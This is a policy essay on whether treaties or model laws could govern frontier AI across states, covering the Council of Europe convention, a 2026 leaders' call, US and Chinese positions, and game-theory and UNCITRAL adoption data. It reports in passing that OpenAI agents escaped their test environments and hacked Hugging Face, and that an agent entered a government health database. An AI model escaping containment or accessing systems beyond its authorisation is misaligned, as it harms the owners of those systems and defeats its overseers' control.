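# Model laws and treaties as instruments for governing frontier AI across states

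## What treaties and model laws are, and where international AI rules stand

A treaty, also called a convention, is a written agreement that is binding under international law on the states that consent to it. A model law is a draft statute that states agree on internationally, and each parliament can pass it unchanged, alter it or ignore it. Governments have used both for decades to give many countries similar rules in trade, finance and criminal law.

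Governments now face the same task with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. The few companies that do this work are mostly in the United States and China, but the consequences cross borders. In July 2026 a swarm of autonomous agents from OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Two months later Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation's review of that September's United Nations meetings, mentions both incidents. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements to the General Assembly. Four years earlier, only five delegations had done so.

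### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Delegations negotiate and adopt a treaty's text, usually inside an international organisation. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state. States then sign the treaty. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) explains on its website that a state that has signed a convention is not yet a party to it.

A signatory becomes a party to a treaty by ratifying it, that is, by consenting to its obligations. In many countries the government needs parliament's approval first. A state that never signed can often accede instead, with the same effect. While a signatory is deciding whether to ratify, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires only that it not defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

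A treaty starts to bind its parties when it enters into force. Many treaties enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified them, so the first to ratify may wait years for enough others to do so. Even then, a treaty can change very little inside a country, because in many legal systems parliament must pass a statute before courts or regulators can apply its terms. This step is called transposition, a term that also covers turning a non-binding text into national law.

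A party to a convention may generally depart from its provisions only where the convention permits reservations, which are formal statements that a state will not accept a particular clause.

### How a model law becomes a statute

The UN General Assembly set up UNCITRAL in 1966 to bring national trade laws closer together, and the commission has produced both treaties and model laws. Its treaties include a convention on contracts for the international sale of goods. Its model laws cover subjects such as commercial arbitration, electronic commerce and public procurement.

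Government delegates at UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, negotiate a model law much as they would a treaty, until the commission adopts the text. States do not sign a model law, because once it reaches a parliament it is effectively a bill like any other, so UNCITRAL has no list of signatories. A ministry fits the text to the national legal system, and parliament votes on it. A national law based on the model is called an enactment. So is a sub-national one, since a province in a federation may be able to act alone.

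The term "non-binding" can mislead because it describes a model law's status between states. Once a country enacts a model law, companies there face an ordinary statute, with whatever penalties parliament wrote into it. But it has made no promise to other countries, so if parliament later weakens or repeals the law, no other government can complain that the country has broken an obligation under the model law.

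Treaty ratifications and model law enactments are also recorded differently. States send their ratifications of a treaty to a depositary (for UNCITRAL's conventions, the UN Secretary-General), whose register is authoritative. UNCITRAL's secretariat lists enactments of a model law when it learns of them, so its tables can omit some laws, and the laws they include can differ greatly from the model text. UNCITRAL's adoption figures for treaties and model laws are therefore not directly comparable.

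### Recommendations, standards and the EU's exception

Model laws are a form of what lawyers call soft law, meaning international texts that states have agreed but that do not legally bind them. The most common kind of soft law for AI is the recommendation. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, adopted one in 2019. All 38 members and eight other states have joined it, and the G20 group of large economies based its AI principles on it. In November 2021 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics backed by 193 countries. These recommendations set out principles and leave each government to work out what law, if any, would satisfy them, whereas a model law is written in statutory language, with definitions, duties and powers that a parliament could vote on.

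*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) concludes that non-binding AI texts have limited practical effect because they impose no direct legal obligation. That may be right, but the conclusion is inferred from the texts' legal form. The study sorts the themes of 13 AI documents and does not measure what any state did after endorsing one.

Technical standards are more detailed and less political. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish specifications that cover, for example, how a company should manage the risks of its AI systems. Companies follow them by choice unless a statute or contract makes them compulsory.

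The European Union has a separate kind of instrument, the regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national enactment and binds companies as well as governments. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a regulation and includes specific duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The EU can legislate this way because its members gave it that power in earlier treaties. No worldwide body has that power over AI, so states outside the EU are left with treaties and soft law.

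### The Council of Europe convention

One treaty on AI is open to states from several continents. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, began studying a possible treaty in 2019 and drafting it in 2022. According to the Council of Europe's overview, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and several Latin American states joined its members in the work. The overview does not list China as a participant. Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

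The treaty focuses more on human rights than on dangerous capabilities. Parties commit to upholding principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, giving people a way to challenge AI decisions that affect them, and assessing risks continually. Authorities must be able to consider banning or suspending particular uses.

Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) determines how far it applies to AI companies. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party must address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention, and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will do the first and Ukraine the second. The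 EU has declared that it will meet the obligation through the AI Act.

The convention excludes national defence altogether, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activity has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion leaves out much of what worries governments about frontier AI, which happens while a company is training and testing a model that nobody outside the company can use yet. A lawyer could argue that the exception covers a test like OpenAI's in July, in which agents escaped and broke into other people's systems. But the exception would then apply because of how the company ran the test, and nothing in the clause covers the decision to train a more capable model.

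The obligations between the parties are also fairly light for a treaty. The parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and no court has compulsory jurisdiction. They report on their own implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that. Any party can withdraw, with effect a little over three months after it gives notice. The text is rigid in other respects. It allows no reservations except one for federal states, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. This unanimity rule is a serious handicap in governing a technology that changes within months.

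The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, twenty months after it opened for signature. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so on those figures the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If all four had arrived in December 2026, the convention could have entered into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

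Two of the signatories illustrate the ordinary work that takes up time after signing. Before the EU could ratify, the European Parliament had to consent and the EU's member governments then had to give final approval. Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, as the Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA reported in *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. North Macedonia signed a week before the EU ratified. Its next steps are a legal analysis before ratification and bringing national law into line with the convention, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

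### The leaders' call of September 2026

The convention was not meant to govern the most capable models, and in 2026 a group of governments began asking for something that would. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement with 22 signatories. The signatories represent the EU and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

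*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, contains three demands. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

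The signatories did not choose a legal instrument, and their demands call for different ones. Testing becomes mandatory only when a legislature requires it, and a model law could help with that. Common standards can be soft law. An agency with inspectors would probably need a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency rests on one, its Statute, and states seem unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to their leading AI laboratories because of a recommendation.

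For now, the call for global oversight of frontier AI is a political statement. It creates no agency and defines no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain, France and India did not sign it at its launch. The United States and China matter most to any rule on frontier development, and both can still sign.

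Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He argued that governments could act now by enforcing existing EU legislation and laws against computer intrusion. The Council of Europe's convention has already taken seven years, which supports his point about delay. Enforcing existing laws, however, works best for harm that has already happened. A prosecutor can use a law against hacking after an AI agent has broken into a database, but can do much less with it beforehand.

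### Washington, Beijing and the companies

Two days after the launch, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States wanted no part in any "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, the term President Donald Trump now prefers for AI. Kratsios accepted international dialogue, provided it did not lead to global governance. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also reports that he proposed national legislation instead, saying that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and "You should do the same for your people."

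The United States is one of the 21 signatories of the Council of Europe convention. It signed on the first day, under the previous administration, but has not ratified the convention, and a signature alone commits a state to little.

Kratsios's position rules out a global regulator and, in practice, any treaty that would create one. It does not rule out a model law, which leaves every decision with national legislatures, but that does not imply support for one. At home, the administration has so far preferred that companies police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identifies as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

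The accord has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* notes that it contains no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. The accord still matters. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, describes the endorsement of outside auditors as a change of course for officials who had distrusted the groups best placed to do the auditing. The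 accord's first layer also covers training, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves alone. And the signers allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Congress would need statutory wording to do that.

China takes nearly the opposite position on institutions. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), it does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, and it has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. But its ambassador, Fu Cong, spent much of his Security Council speech on technological monopoly and poorer countries' access to AI, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Fu also said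 that technology companies should submit to regulation by law. So far there is little sign that China would accept international limits on its own laboratories, even though it supports a UN forum.

The United States and China have agreed only on a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents, which they settled on after Trump met President Xi Jinping in late September. A dedicated dialogue is due in November. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express column by an Indian defence and technology adviser, is the source for these terms and calls the mechanism a "minimum foundation". As the column describes it, the mechanism is for sharing news of incidents and places no duty on model developers.

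The same column warns that soft law is not always quick. A UN group of government experts on cyber security first met in 2004, but it was 2015 before such a group produced 11 voluntary norms of state behaviour. The norms took eleven years, even though they were non-binding from the start, because the delegates worked by consensus and the main adversaries had to agree. Making an agreement non-binding removes the need for ratification but does not shorten negotiations over its content.

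A government that wants common rules for frontier AI finds one treaty that is not yet in force and largely omits AI development, a set of principles with no accompanying statutory text, and a leading AI power that rejects global control and tells other countries to write their own laws. Lawyers and advocates have already drafted model laws on AI and proposed treaties on frontier AI. The case for model laws rests heavily on the claim that states adopt them more readily than they ratify treaties. Is that true? If so, what would a model law have to contain for frontier AI rules to hold when states have not promised each other to keep them?

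## Deciding whether the problem needs a binding promise

A government can pass a law on AI without any promises from other governments. Whether it also needs those promises depends on how much other governments' choices affect the law's value at home. Some rules benefit a state that adopts them alone, while others help only if other states adopt them too. The difficult rules are those that each state would like the others to follow while it carries on as before. A model law containing such rules will probably fail unless something else changes what a state gains by ignoring it.

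### Rules worth having alone

States often adopt an international text simply because it improves on the law they have. Kozuka (2007), in *The Economic Implications of Uniformity in Law*, asked when a state that considers only its own benefit would join a uniform law, and found that this motive was at least partly behind most such texts. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 shielded a young airline industry from unlimited liability for accidents. Seventy years later, governments wanted more protection for passengers and quickly joined its replacement, the Montreal Convention.

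A treaty adds little when a state would benefit from a rule even if no other state adopted it. The state would follow the rule anyway, and a model law gives it a competent draft. But governments have to agree on what counts as an improvement, and Kozuka thinks their preferences diverge more often than they coincide. Rules on carrying goods by sea were fairly uniform until the Hamburg Rules of 1978 offered a version more favorable to cargo owners. Nearly thirty years later, that uniformity had still not returned.

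Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, applies similar reasoning to AI in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026), published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He argues that a pause in development requires each state to give up an advantage while trusting its rivals to do the same, whereas some restraints benefit a state whatever its rivals do. His examples are a rule that a human must authorise lethal force and a channel for crisis communication between major powers. Neither example fits perfectly. A crisis channel works only if both sides use it. The rule on lethal force is worth adopting alone only if human approval causes no important disadvantage in battle, and a general who thinks it slows his forces will want the enemy to adopt it first.

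### Rules that pay only if they match

Kozuka's example of a matching rule is the side of the road on which people drive. Two states each get 10 if they choose the same side and −5 if they choose different sides. Neither side is better in itself, but once the states match, neither has any reason to change, because switching alone would leave it 15 worse off.

The payoff of 15 has to cover the cost of switching sides of the road. It may not be enough for a state that must rebuild its junctions and replace its buses, and countries still drive on different sides. Kozuka concludes that states will seldom adopt a uniform law just for the sake of uniformity, partly because companies can deal with most differences in commercial law by contract.

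States that do want to match need a way to agree on one version, and almost any way will do. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give the example of the Olympic Games. Several governments may want to host, but once the International Olympic Committee has chosen a city, the losers do not stage rival games, even though the committee is not a governmental body and no treaty stops them. The bargaining beforehand can be hard, since each state may want its own version to become the common one. Guzman and Meyer also see a case for a treaty when governments cannot be sure what the others stand to gain. They may believe that everyone wants to match and later discover that one of them benefits from departing from the common version.

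A matching rule also becomes more valuable as more states join, which helps to explain why so many have joined the New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards. But a convention with many parties is hard to amend. Kozuka mentions the European convention on road haulage, whose many parties struggled to raise its cap on compensation after it had become far too low. Tests for AI models go out of date much faster than compensation caps, so states that want to match their tests have good reason to keep them out of a treaty's text.

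### Rules each state wants the others to follow

A rule might require AI developers to hold back a model until it passes safety tests. Both states are safer if both enact it, but a state that enacts it alone delays its own companies while the other's move ahead. The invented payoffs below illustrate the problem, with State A's first in each cell.

| | B enacts | B does not enact |
|---|---|---|
| **A enacts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
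| **A does not enact** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B enacts, A gets 3 by enacting and 4 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets 0 by enacting and 1 by staying out. Staying out is better for A by 1 either way, and the same is true for B. So neither enacts, and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both enacted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better drafting would not help, because both governments may already think the text is excellent.

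A penalty on non-enactors changes the result if it is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, staying out yields 2.5 when B enacts, against 3 for enacting. When B does not enact, staying out yields −0.5, against 0 for enacting. Enacting is then the better choice whatever B does, and if both enact, neither is penalized. The penalty need not come from a court. Other states or markets can impose it, for instance after a listing. But it has to apply to a state even when its rival also stays out. If only enacting states impose penalties, nobody can impose them until some state enacts, so both governments can stay out and still get 1 each.

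A legislature can also protect itself against going first. With conditional commencement, it passes the law now, but the law takes effect only once named states, or enough states, have passed equivalent ones. Suppose both legislatures use such a clause. If A passes its law and B does nothing, A's law lies dormant and A gets 1 instead of 0. If B passes one as well, both laws start and each state gets 3. Passing the law can no longer leave A worse off than doing nothing. (If B had enacted unconditionally, A could still stay out and collect 4.)

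The clause does not prevent cheating later. Once both laws are in force, each state can still get 4 by quietly stopping enforcement of its own. Suppose A does so, and B finds out after a year and lets its law lapse. A gains 1 for one year and loses 2 in every year after that, which makes cheating a poor choice if the two states expect to deal with each other for a long time. Cheating is much more attractive if a year's lead is decisive, because B's response then comes too late. Chatham House, a London research institute, describes the contest between the United States and China roughly this way, as a race for a strategic advantage that the loser could not match.

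### What a treaty adds and what it costs

A treaty can supply some of the missing penalty. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, explains that states use treaties to make their promises more credible by staking their reputation on them. If a state breaks a treaty, others trust its later promises less and offer less in return. In the example above, a treaty solves the problem if that loss is greater than 1.

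Rivals have sometimes cooperated without a treaty in force. President Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration did not intend to ratify it. Guzman and Meyer recount that both sides still kept to its rules for several years, each on condition that the other did. However, according to Lipson's notes, Reagan was accusing Moscow of violations by 1984. He could point to a particular missile that the Soviets had flight-tested, but a government would find it much harder to identify a rival's secret training run.

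States often choose something weaker than a treaty, even though treaties make promises more credible. Guzman and Meyer's explanation is that breaking a treaty hurts everyone concerned. A court can make a company that breaches a contract pay damages to the other side, but when a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers and nobody gains from that loss. A treaty is therefore worth having only if the benefit of the violations it prevents exceeds the extra harm from those it fails to prevent.

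The payoffs above give a rough idea of the trade-off. One state's cheating cuts the pair's total from 6 to 4, so each violation that a treaty prevents saves 2. Suppose a state that breaks the treaty loses 3 in reputation, and that states are occasionally tempted enough to cheat anyway. To be worthwhile, the treaty then has to prevent more than three violations for every two that still happen. A treaty on frontier AI may prevent few violations, because reputation will not restrain a state that expects a decisive lead. But a single violation could do so much harm that even a modest chance of preventing it justifies a treaty.

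Lipson also gives practical reasons for informal agreements, which let governments avoid the obstacles to ratification, settle matters quickly and quietly, and change or renounce the deal later. Guzman and Meyer think that writers exaggerate the advantage of avoiding ratification. Authoritarian governments seldom have a legislature that can stop them, and in Westminster systems the executive normally controls parliament. Even the US president can choose among a treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate, an agreement that needs a simple majority in both houses, and an executive agreement that needs no vote.

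The argument about ratification supports model laws even less. Lipson was writing about deals between governments that no parliament had to pass, such as the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis. A model law spares states ratification, but a legislature must always enact it. In the United States, enacting one at the federal level would require a majority in both houses of Congress, which is also enough to approve one kind of international agreement.

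Model laws also differ from the non-binding agreements that Guzman and Meyer analyse, which are mostly promises and so lead other states to expect certain behaviour. A state that helps to write a model law has not promised to enact it, so it loses almost no reputation by doing nothing. This weakens the case for model laws where states are tempted to cheat, and if anything the theory of soft law makes such laws look stronger than they are.

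Theorists disagree about why soft law is flexible. Lipson treats ease of modification as one of its attractions. Guzman and Meyer reply that a non-binding text is no easier to amend formally, because every state must still agree if the rules require unanimity. In their view, soft law is flexible because a state loses less by departing from the text and hoping that others follow. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 states that coordinate their nuclear exports through non-binding guidelines, had long barred civilian nuclear trade with India. The United States negotiated its own deal with India anyway in 2005 and 2006, and in September 2008 the group allowed the trade.

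That method suits rules that will soon be out of date, as most rules on frontier AI will be. But Guzman and Meyer expect it to work only when one state, or a small group of like-minded states, can lead the others to a new version. The United States and China are not like-minded, and if each announced its own revision, states could be left without a common rule. A leading AI power that updates a safety rule for everyone may well also have a commercial reason to loosen it.

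An agreement's legal force is also separate from how much it demands. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala 2005) distinguishes an agreement's legal status from its substance and from how compliance is checked. The nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia concluded in 2002 was binding, but it codified cuts that both presidents had already announced. The Basel Accord sets capital standards for banks, though the committee behind it never intended it to have legal force. Like Raustiala, Guzman and Meyer think a non-binding agreement can change behaviour more than a treaty, because states may accept stricter terms if the agreement isn't binding.

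This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for a model law on frontier AI. The Council of Europe's convention is binding but leaves out most research and development. A model law could include a precise duty to test models during training, because delegations could agree to the text without committing their countries to it. The risk is that a weak model law makes a better instrument harder to adopt. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, argue that binding and non-binding instruments often work against each other. For example, a government that disliked a proposed treaty could promote a milder model law and call that the international standard.

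### Where frontier AI measures fall

Guarding model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is the easiest case to decide. A thief who copies the weights has most of what is needed to run the model. A state that makes its developers protect them also protects its own lead, whatever its rivals do, so a model law should be enough. However, other countries would also suffer if criminals stole the weights, and a government that counts only its own losses may accept weaker security than those countries want.

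Incident reporting involves several measures. Requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own government is worthwhile even if other states don't do the same. Comparing incidents across borders requires states to use the same definitions and forms. Telling a rival about a failure that reveals a weakness is much less attractive, because each government would rather receive such reports than send them. The incident mechanism that the United States and China agreed on in September will work best for events that both want to hear about quickly, such as an AI agent from one country getting loose in the other's networks.

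Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, divide in a similar way. A government gains useful information by testing models at home. If several governments use the same methods, they can compare results, and companies need not repeat every test. The temptation to cheat arises when a bad result delays a release, because companies in countries without the rule can go ahead. A model law on evaluations could therefore spread easily if it only requires information, but stall if it lets a regulator stop a launch.

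Limits on training come closest to the prisoner's dilemma, since the state that observes them bears the burden and every state shares the safety. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from that game. Cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Repeated play, sudden weapons breakthroughs and the option of a pre-emptive strike all make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation could emerge only when Root adds risks that both countries share, such as misuse or AI systems that do not pursue their makers' aims.

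The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates how large the shared risk would have to be. In its model, each side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If only one side builds it, there is some chance of a catastrophe for both. If there is no catastrophe, the builder wins and the other side loses. If both build it, each has an even chance of being first.

Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9, and both states holding back 0. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, a state that builds while its rival holds back can expect 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. That is more than 0, so it builds. At a 20% risk it can expect 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it prefers to hold back as long as its rival does. The threshold is 10%. It rises to 50% if catastrophe is worth −1 and falls to 1% if catastrophe is worth −99.

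Above the threshold, the two states are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Both prefer to hold back together, but if one builds, the other wants to build too. Conditional commencement suits this situation well because it removes the loss from going first, and a state that can see its rival holding back gains nothing by cheating. As the post acknowledges, the difficulty is seeing whether the rival is holding back. Below the threshold, each state would still be tempted to cheat under the same pair of laws.

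The calculation depends on how large leaders think the risk is and how they weigh it. One reader of the post objected that leaders who expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death might accept the gamble. The author doubted that many government decision-makers think that way. A more ordinary problem is that two governments can disagree about the risk. With the payoffs above, if Beijing puts the risk at 20% and Washington puts it at 2%, Washington still gains by building while Beijing holds back, so Beijing has no reason to rely on Washington's restraint. The two would then need a promise backed by a penalty, even though one is sincerely worried.

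So far, most governments act as though safety rules would make them fall behind in AI. Chatham House reports that calls for a slowdown often meet this objection, and that companies resist even transparency duties because competition rewards secrecy and speed. The objection is strong against a training limit that only one country observes, but much weaker against requiring developers to guard model weights or report incidents to their own government, which slows them down far less.

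### Why a few host states matter more than the number of adopters

Each state that adopts a matching rule makes it more useful to the others. A limit on frontier training, by contrast, has an effect only where developers train frontier models. If 150 countries enacted such a limit but the United States and China did not, very few training runs would change.

The United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, according to Chatham House, which cites $110 billion of private investment in the United States and an expected $98 billion in China for 2025. Many poorer countries have no frontier developers and care more about getting access to the technology than about restraining it. They could enact a limit on training and give up almost nothing, so a large number of enactments might be very weak evidence that the limit works.

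A government that hosts a developer can do a great deal alone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and according to Amir the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. No other country had to pass a law. But Anthropic pointed out that the vulnerability behind the order could already be reproduced in rival companies' systems, so a host state could not remove the danger by acting against one company.

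The small number of host states makes reciprocity easier. Guzman and Meyer explain that in a large multilateral agreement, threats to stop complying are rarely credible, because the other members will not abandon a useful arrangement over one small country's breach. Between two leading powers the threat is believable, because either one's withdrawal would matter a great deal to the other, which also gives each of them something close to a veto.

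Other states still have some influence. A large market can set conditions for selling there, and most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. But Chatham House sees little sign so far that the EU is setting the global standard for AI, as the EU has hoped to do. States with data centres or chip factories also matter, such as Taiwan, home to TSMC, which makes many of the most advanced chips. And if the United States and China did limit training, developers might look for a country that had not, so more states' laws would matter.

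For now, the United States and China, the two main host states, both have reasons to refuse a binding agreement. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept by treaty what it could legislate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training processes. A model law avoids both objections, but it gives neither government an agreed way to check whether the other is enforcing its law.

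## Are model laws adopted more readily than treaties?

Model laws are not generally adopted more readily than treaties. In trade law, which has the longest record, states have adopted model laws faster than treaties on some subjects and more slowly on others. The subject seems to matter more than the legal form. Simple totals are higher for model laws, partly because UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, requires much less evidence to list an enactment than a ratification.

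UNCITRAL promotes 14 conventions and 21 model laws, according to UNCITRAL's *Highlights from 2025 NLA Activities* (2026). Four subjects have one of each:

- Electronic commerce: a 1996 model law gives electronic documents the same legal standing as paper ones, and a 2005 convention does so for contracts between companies in different countries.
- Secured lending: a 2016 model law covers loans backed by movable property such as machinery. A 2001 convention covers only receivables, the money that customers owe a business, when the business transfers them to someone else, such as a lender.
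- Mediation, in which an outsider helps two sides to settle but cannot impose a result: a model law of 2002, amended in 2018, deals mainly with how mediation works. The Singapore Convention of 2018 makes courts enforce settlements from other countries.
- Arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides the dispute: a 1985 model law sets out how to conduct it, and the New York Convention of 1958 makes courts enforce foreign awards.

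The counts below come from UNCITRAL's (2026) overview, dated 1 September, and from the commission's status pages for each text. Each rate is the total divided by the number of years from the text's adoption to 2026.

| Subject | Model law | States listed | Per year | Convention | Parties | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic commerce | 1996 | 88 | 2.9 | 2005 | 21 | 1.0 |
| Secured lending | 2016 | 11 | 1.1 | 2001 | 2 | 0.1 |
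| Mediation | 2002, amended 2018 | 33 | 1.4 | 2018 | 23 | 2.9 |
| Arbitration | 1985, amended 2006 | 93 | 2.3 | 1958 | 172 | 2.5 |

Model laws lead on three of the four subjects by total, but on only two by yearly rate.

A text's average adoption rate over its whole life can mislead, because adoption slows once few willing states remain. UNCITRAL's *Status of conventions and model laws* (2014) shows that the New York Convention had 149 parties in May 2014. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (2024) shows 172 by April 2024, and the convention has not gained any since. It is therefore fairer to compare the two texts in each pair at the same age.

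| Subject | Years after adoption | States with the model law | Parties to the convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic commerce | 21 | at least 71 | 21 |
| Secured lending | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Mediation | 8 | 12 | 23 |
| Arbitration | about 40 | 93 | 116 |

The figure of 71 is a minimum because UNCITRAL gives only the year of the latest law for some states. The count of six enactments in secured lending excludes five laws older than the model law. UNCITRAL counted 116 parties to the New York Convention in 1998.

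Annual figures vary too much to settle the question. For 2024, UNCITRAL (2025) reported nine enactments of its model laws, compared with two ratifications and 16 signatures of its conventions. A year later, nine states joined the conventions on mediation and electronic commerce alone.

### What counts as adoption

A state's legislation need only be "based on or influenced by" a model law for UNCITRAL to list the state under it. This loose test affects how many states are counted as adopters, which is a separate problem from how faithfully they enacted the text.

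Some listed laws cannot be adoptions in any ordinary sense because they predate the model law. New Zealand's secured lending law dates from 1999, seventeen years before the model. UNCITRAL marks it and four others on the list as older than the model but similar in approach. The mediation list includes a Honduran law from 2000, two years before UNCITRAL adopted the first version of that model law. Any influence in these cases ran from the national law to the model.

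A country also counts as one state even if only parts of it have enacted the model law. China is on the arbitration list solely because of Hong Kong and Macao, and the United Kingdom because of Scotland, Bermuda and the British Virgin Islands. The United States is listed because of eight states and Puerto Rico. All three countries are parties to the New York Convention.

UNCITRAL also gives totals by jurisdiction, which are even harder to compare with treaty membership. The total for the electronic commerce model law is 171 jurisdictions, of which 53 are American and 13 Canadian. That figure counts provinces such as Prince Edward Island separately, whereas the convention's 21 parties are countries such as Russia.

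Other errors make the model law totals too low. For example, UNCITRAL first listed a Costa Rican insolvency law of 2021 in its report for 2024. The Singapore Convention on Mediation website, which gives the same total of 33 states for the mediation model law, says the true figure could well be higher.

Ratifications also vary in what they commit a state to. At least eight of the Singapore Convention's 23 parties have limited their obligations, according to UNCITRAL. Five of them, including Japan and Israel, apply the convention only if the parties to a settlement have agreed that it should apply. A company in one of these countries may get less from the ratification than it would from a faithful enactment of the model law.

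### Electronic commerce

Electronic commerce provides the best evidence that states prefer model laws. Since 2006, governments have been able to adopt the model law, the convention or both. In that time, 49 states have passed a first law based on the model, excluding laws that UNCITRAL marks as updates to earlier ones, while UNCITRAL records 21 parties to the convention.

Thirty states had adopted the model law before 2006, so counting its adoptions from that year leaves out the governments keenest on reform. The model law has still gained more than twice as many states as the convention since then, but the gap has narrowed. It gained 27 states and the convention six from 2006 to 2014, compared with 22 and 15 since 2015.

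The convention's text has also spread well beyond the states that joined it. On its model law list, UNCITRAL marks 34 states as having legislation that includes substantive provisions of the convention, and 26 of them have not joined it. Including the 21 parties, 47 states have joined the convention or copied part of it.

In Australia, for example, the federal parliament and all eight state and territory legislatures on the list updated their laws between 2010 and 2013, and all of those laws include provisions from the convention. Australia has still not become a party to the convention, so the usual count treats these laws only as enactments of the model law.

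A likely reason so many states have stopped short of joining the electronic commerce convention is that a state gets most of the benefit by copying the rules. Once its courts recognise electronic contracts, joining mainly adds a promise to other governments that the rules will stay. The burden of joining hardly explains the pattern, because UNCITRAL says that becoming a party has no financial implications, needs no dedicated national body and brings no reporting duty.

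Many governments want both the convention and the model law. Thirteen of the convention's 21 parties are also listed as having legislation based on the model law. Of the ten states that have signed but not ratified the convention, seven have such legislation, including China, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Failure to ratify is therefore weak evidence that a government dislikes the rules.

### Secured lending

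The model law leads the treaty by 11 states to 2 in secured lending, or by 6 to 2 if the older laws are excluded, but these numbers are very small. Four of the six newer laws date from 2017, the year after UNCITRAL adopted the model. Only two have followed since, in the Philippines and Timor-Leste.

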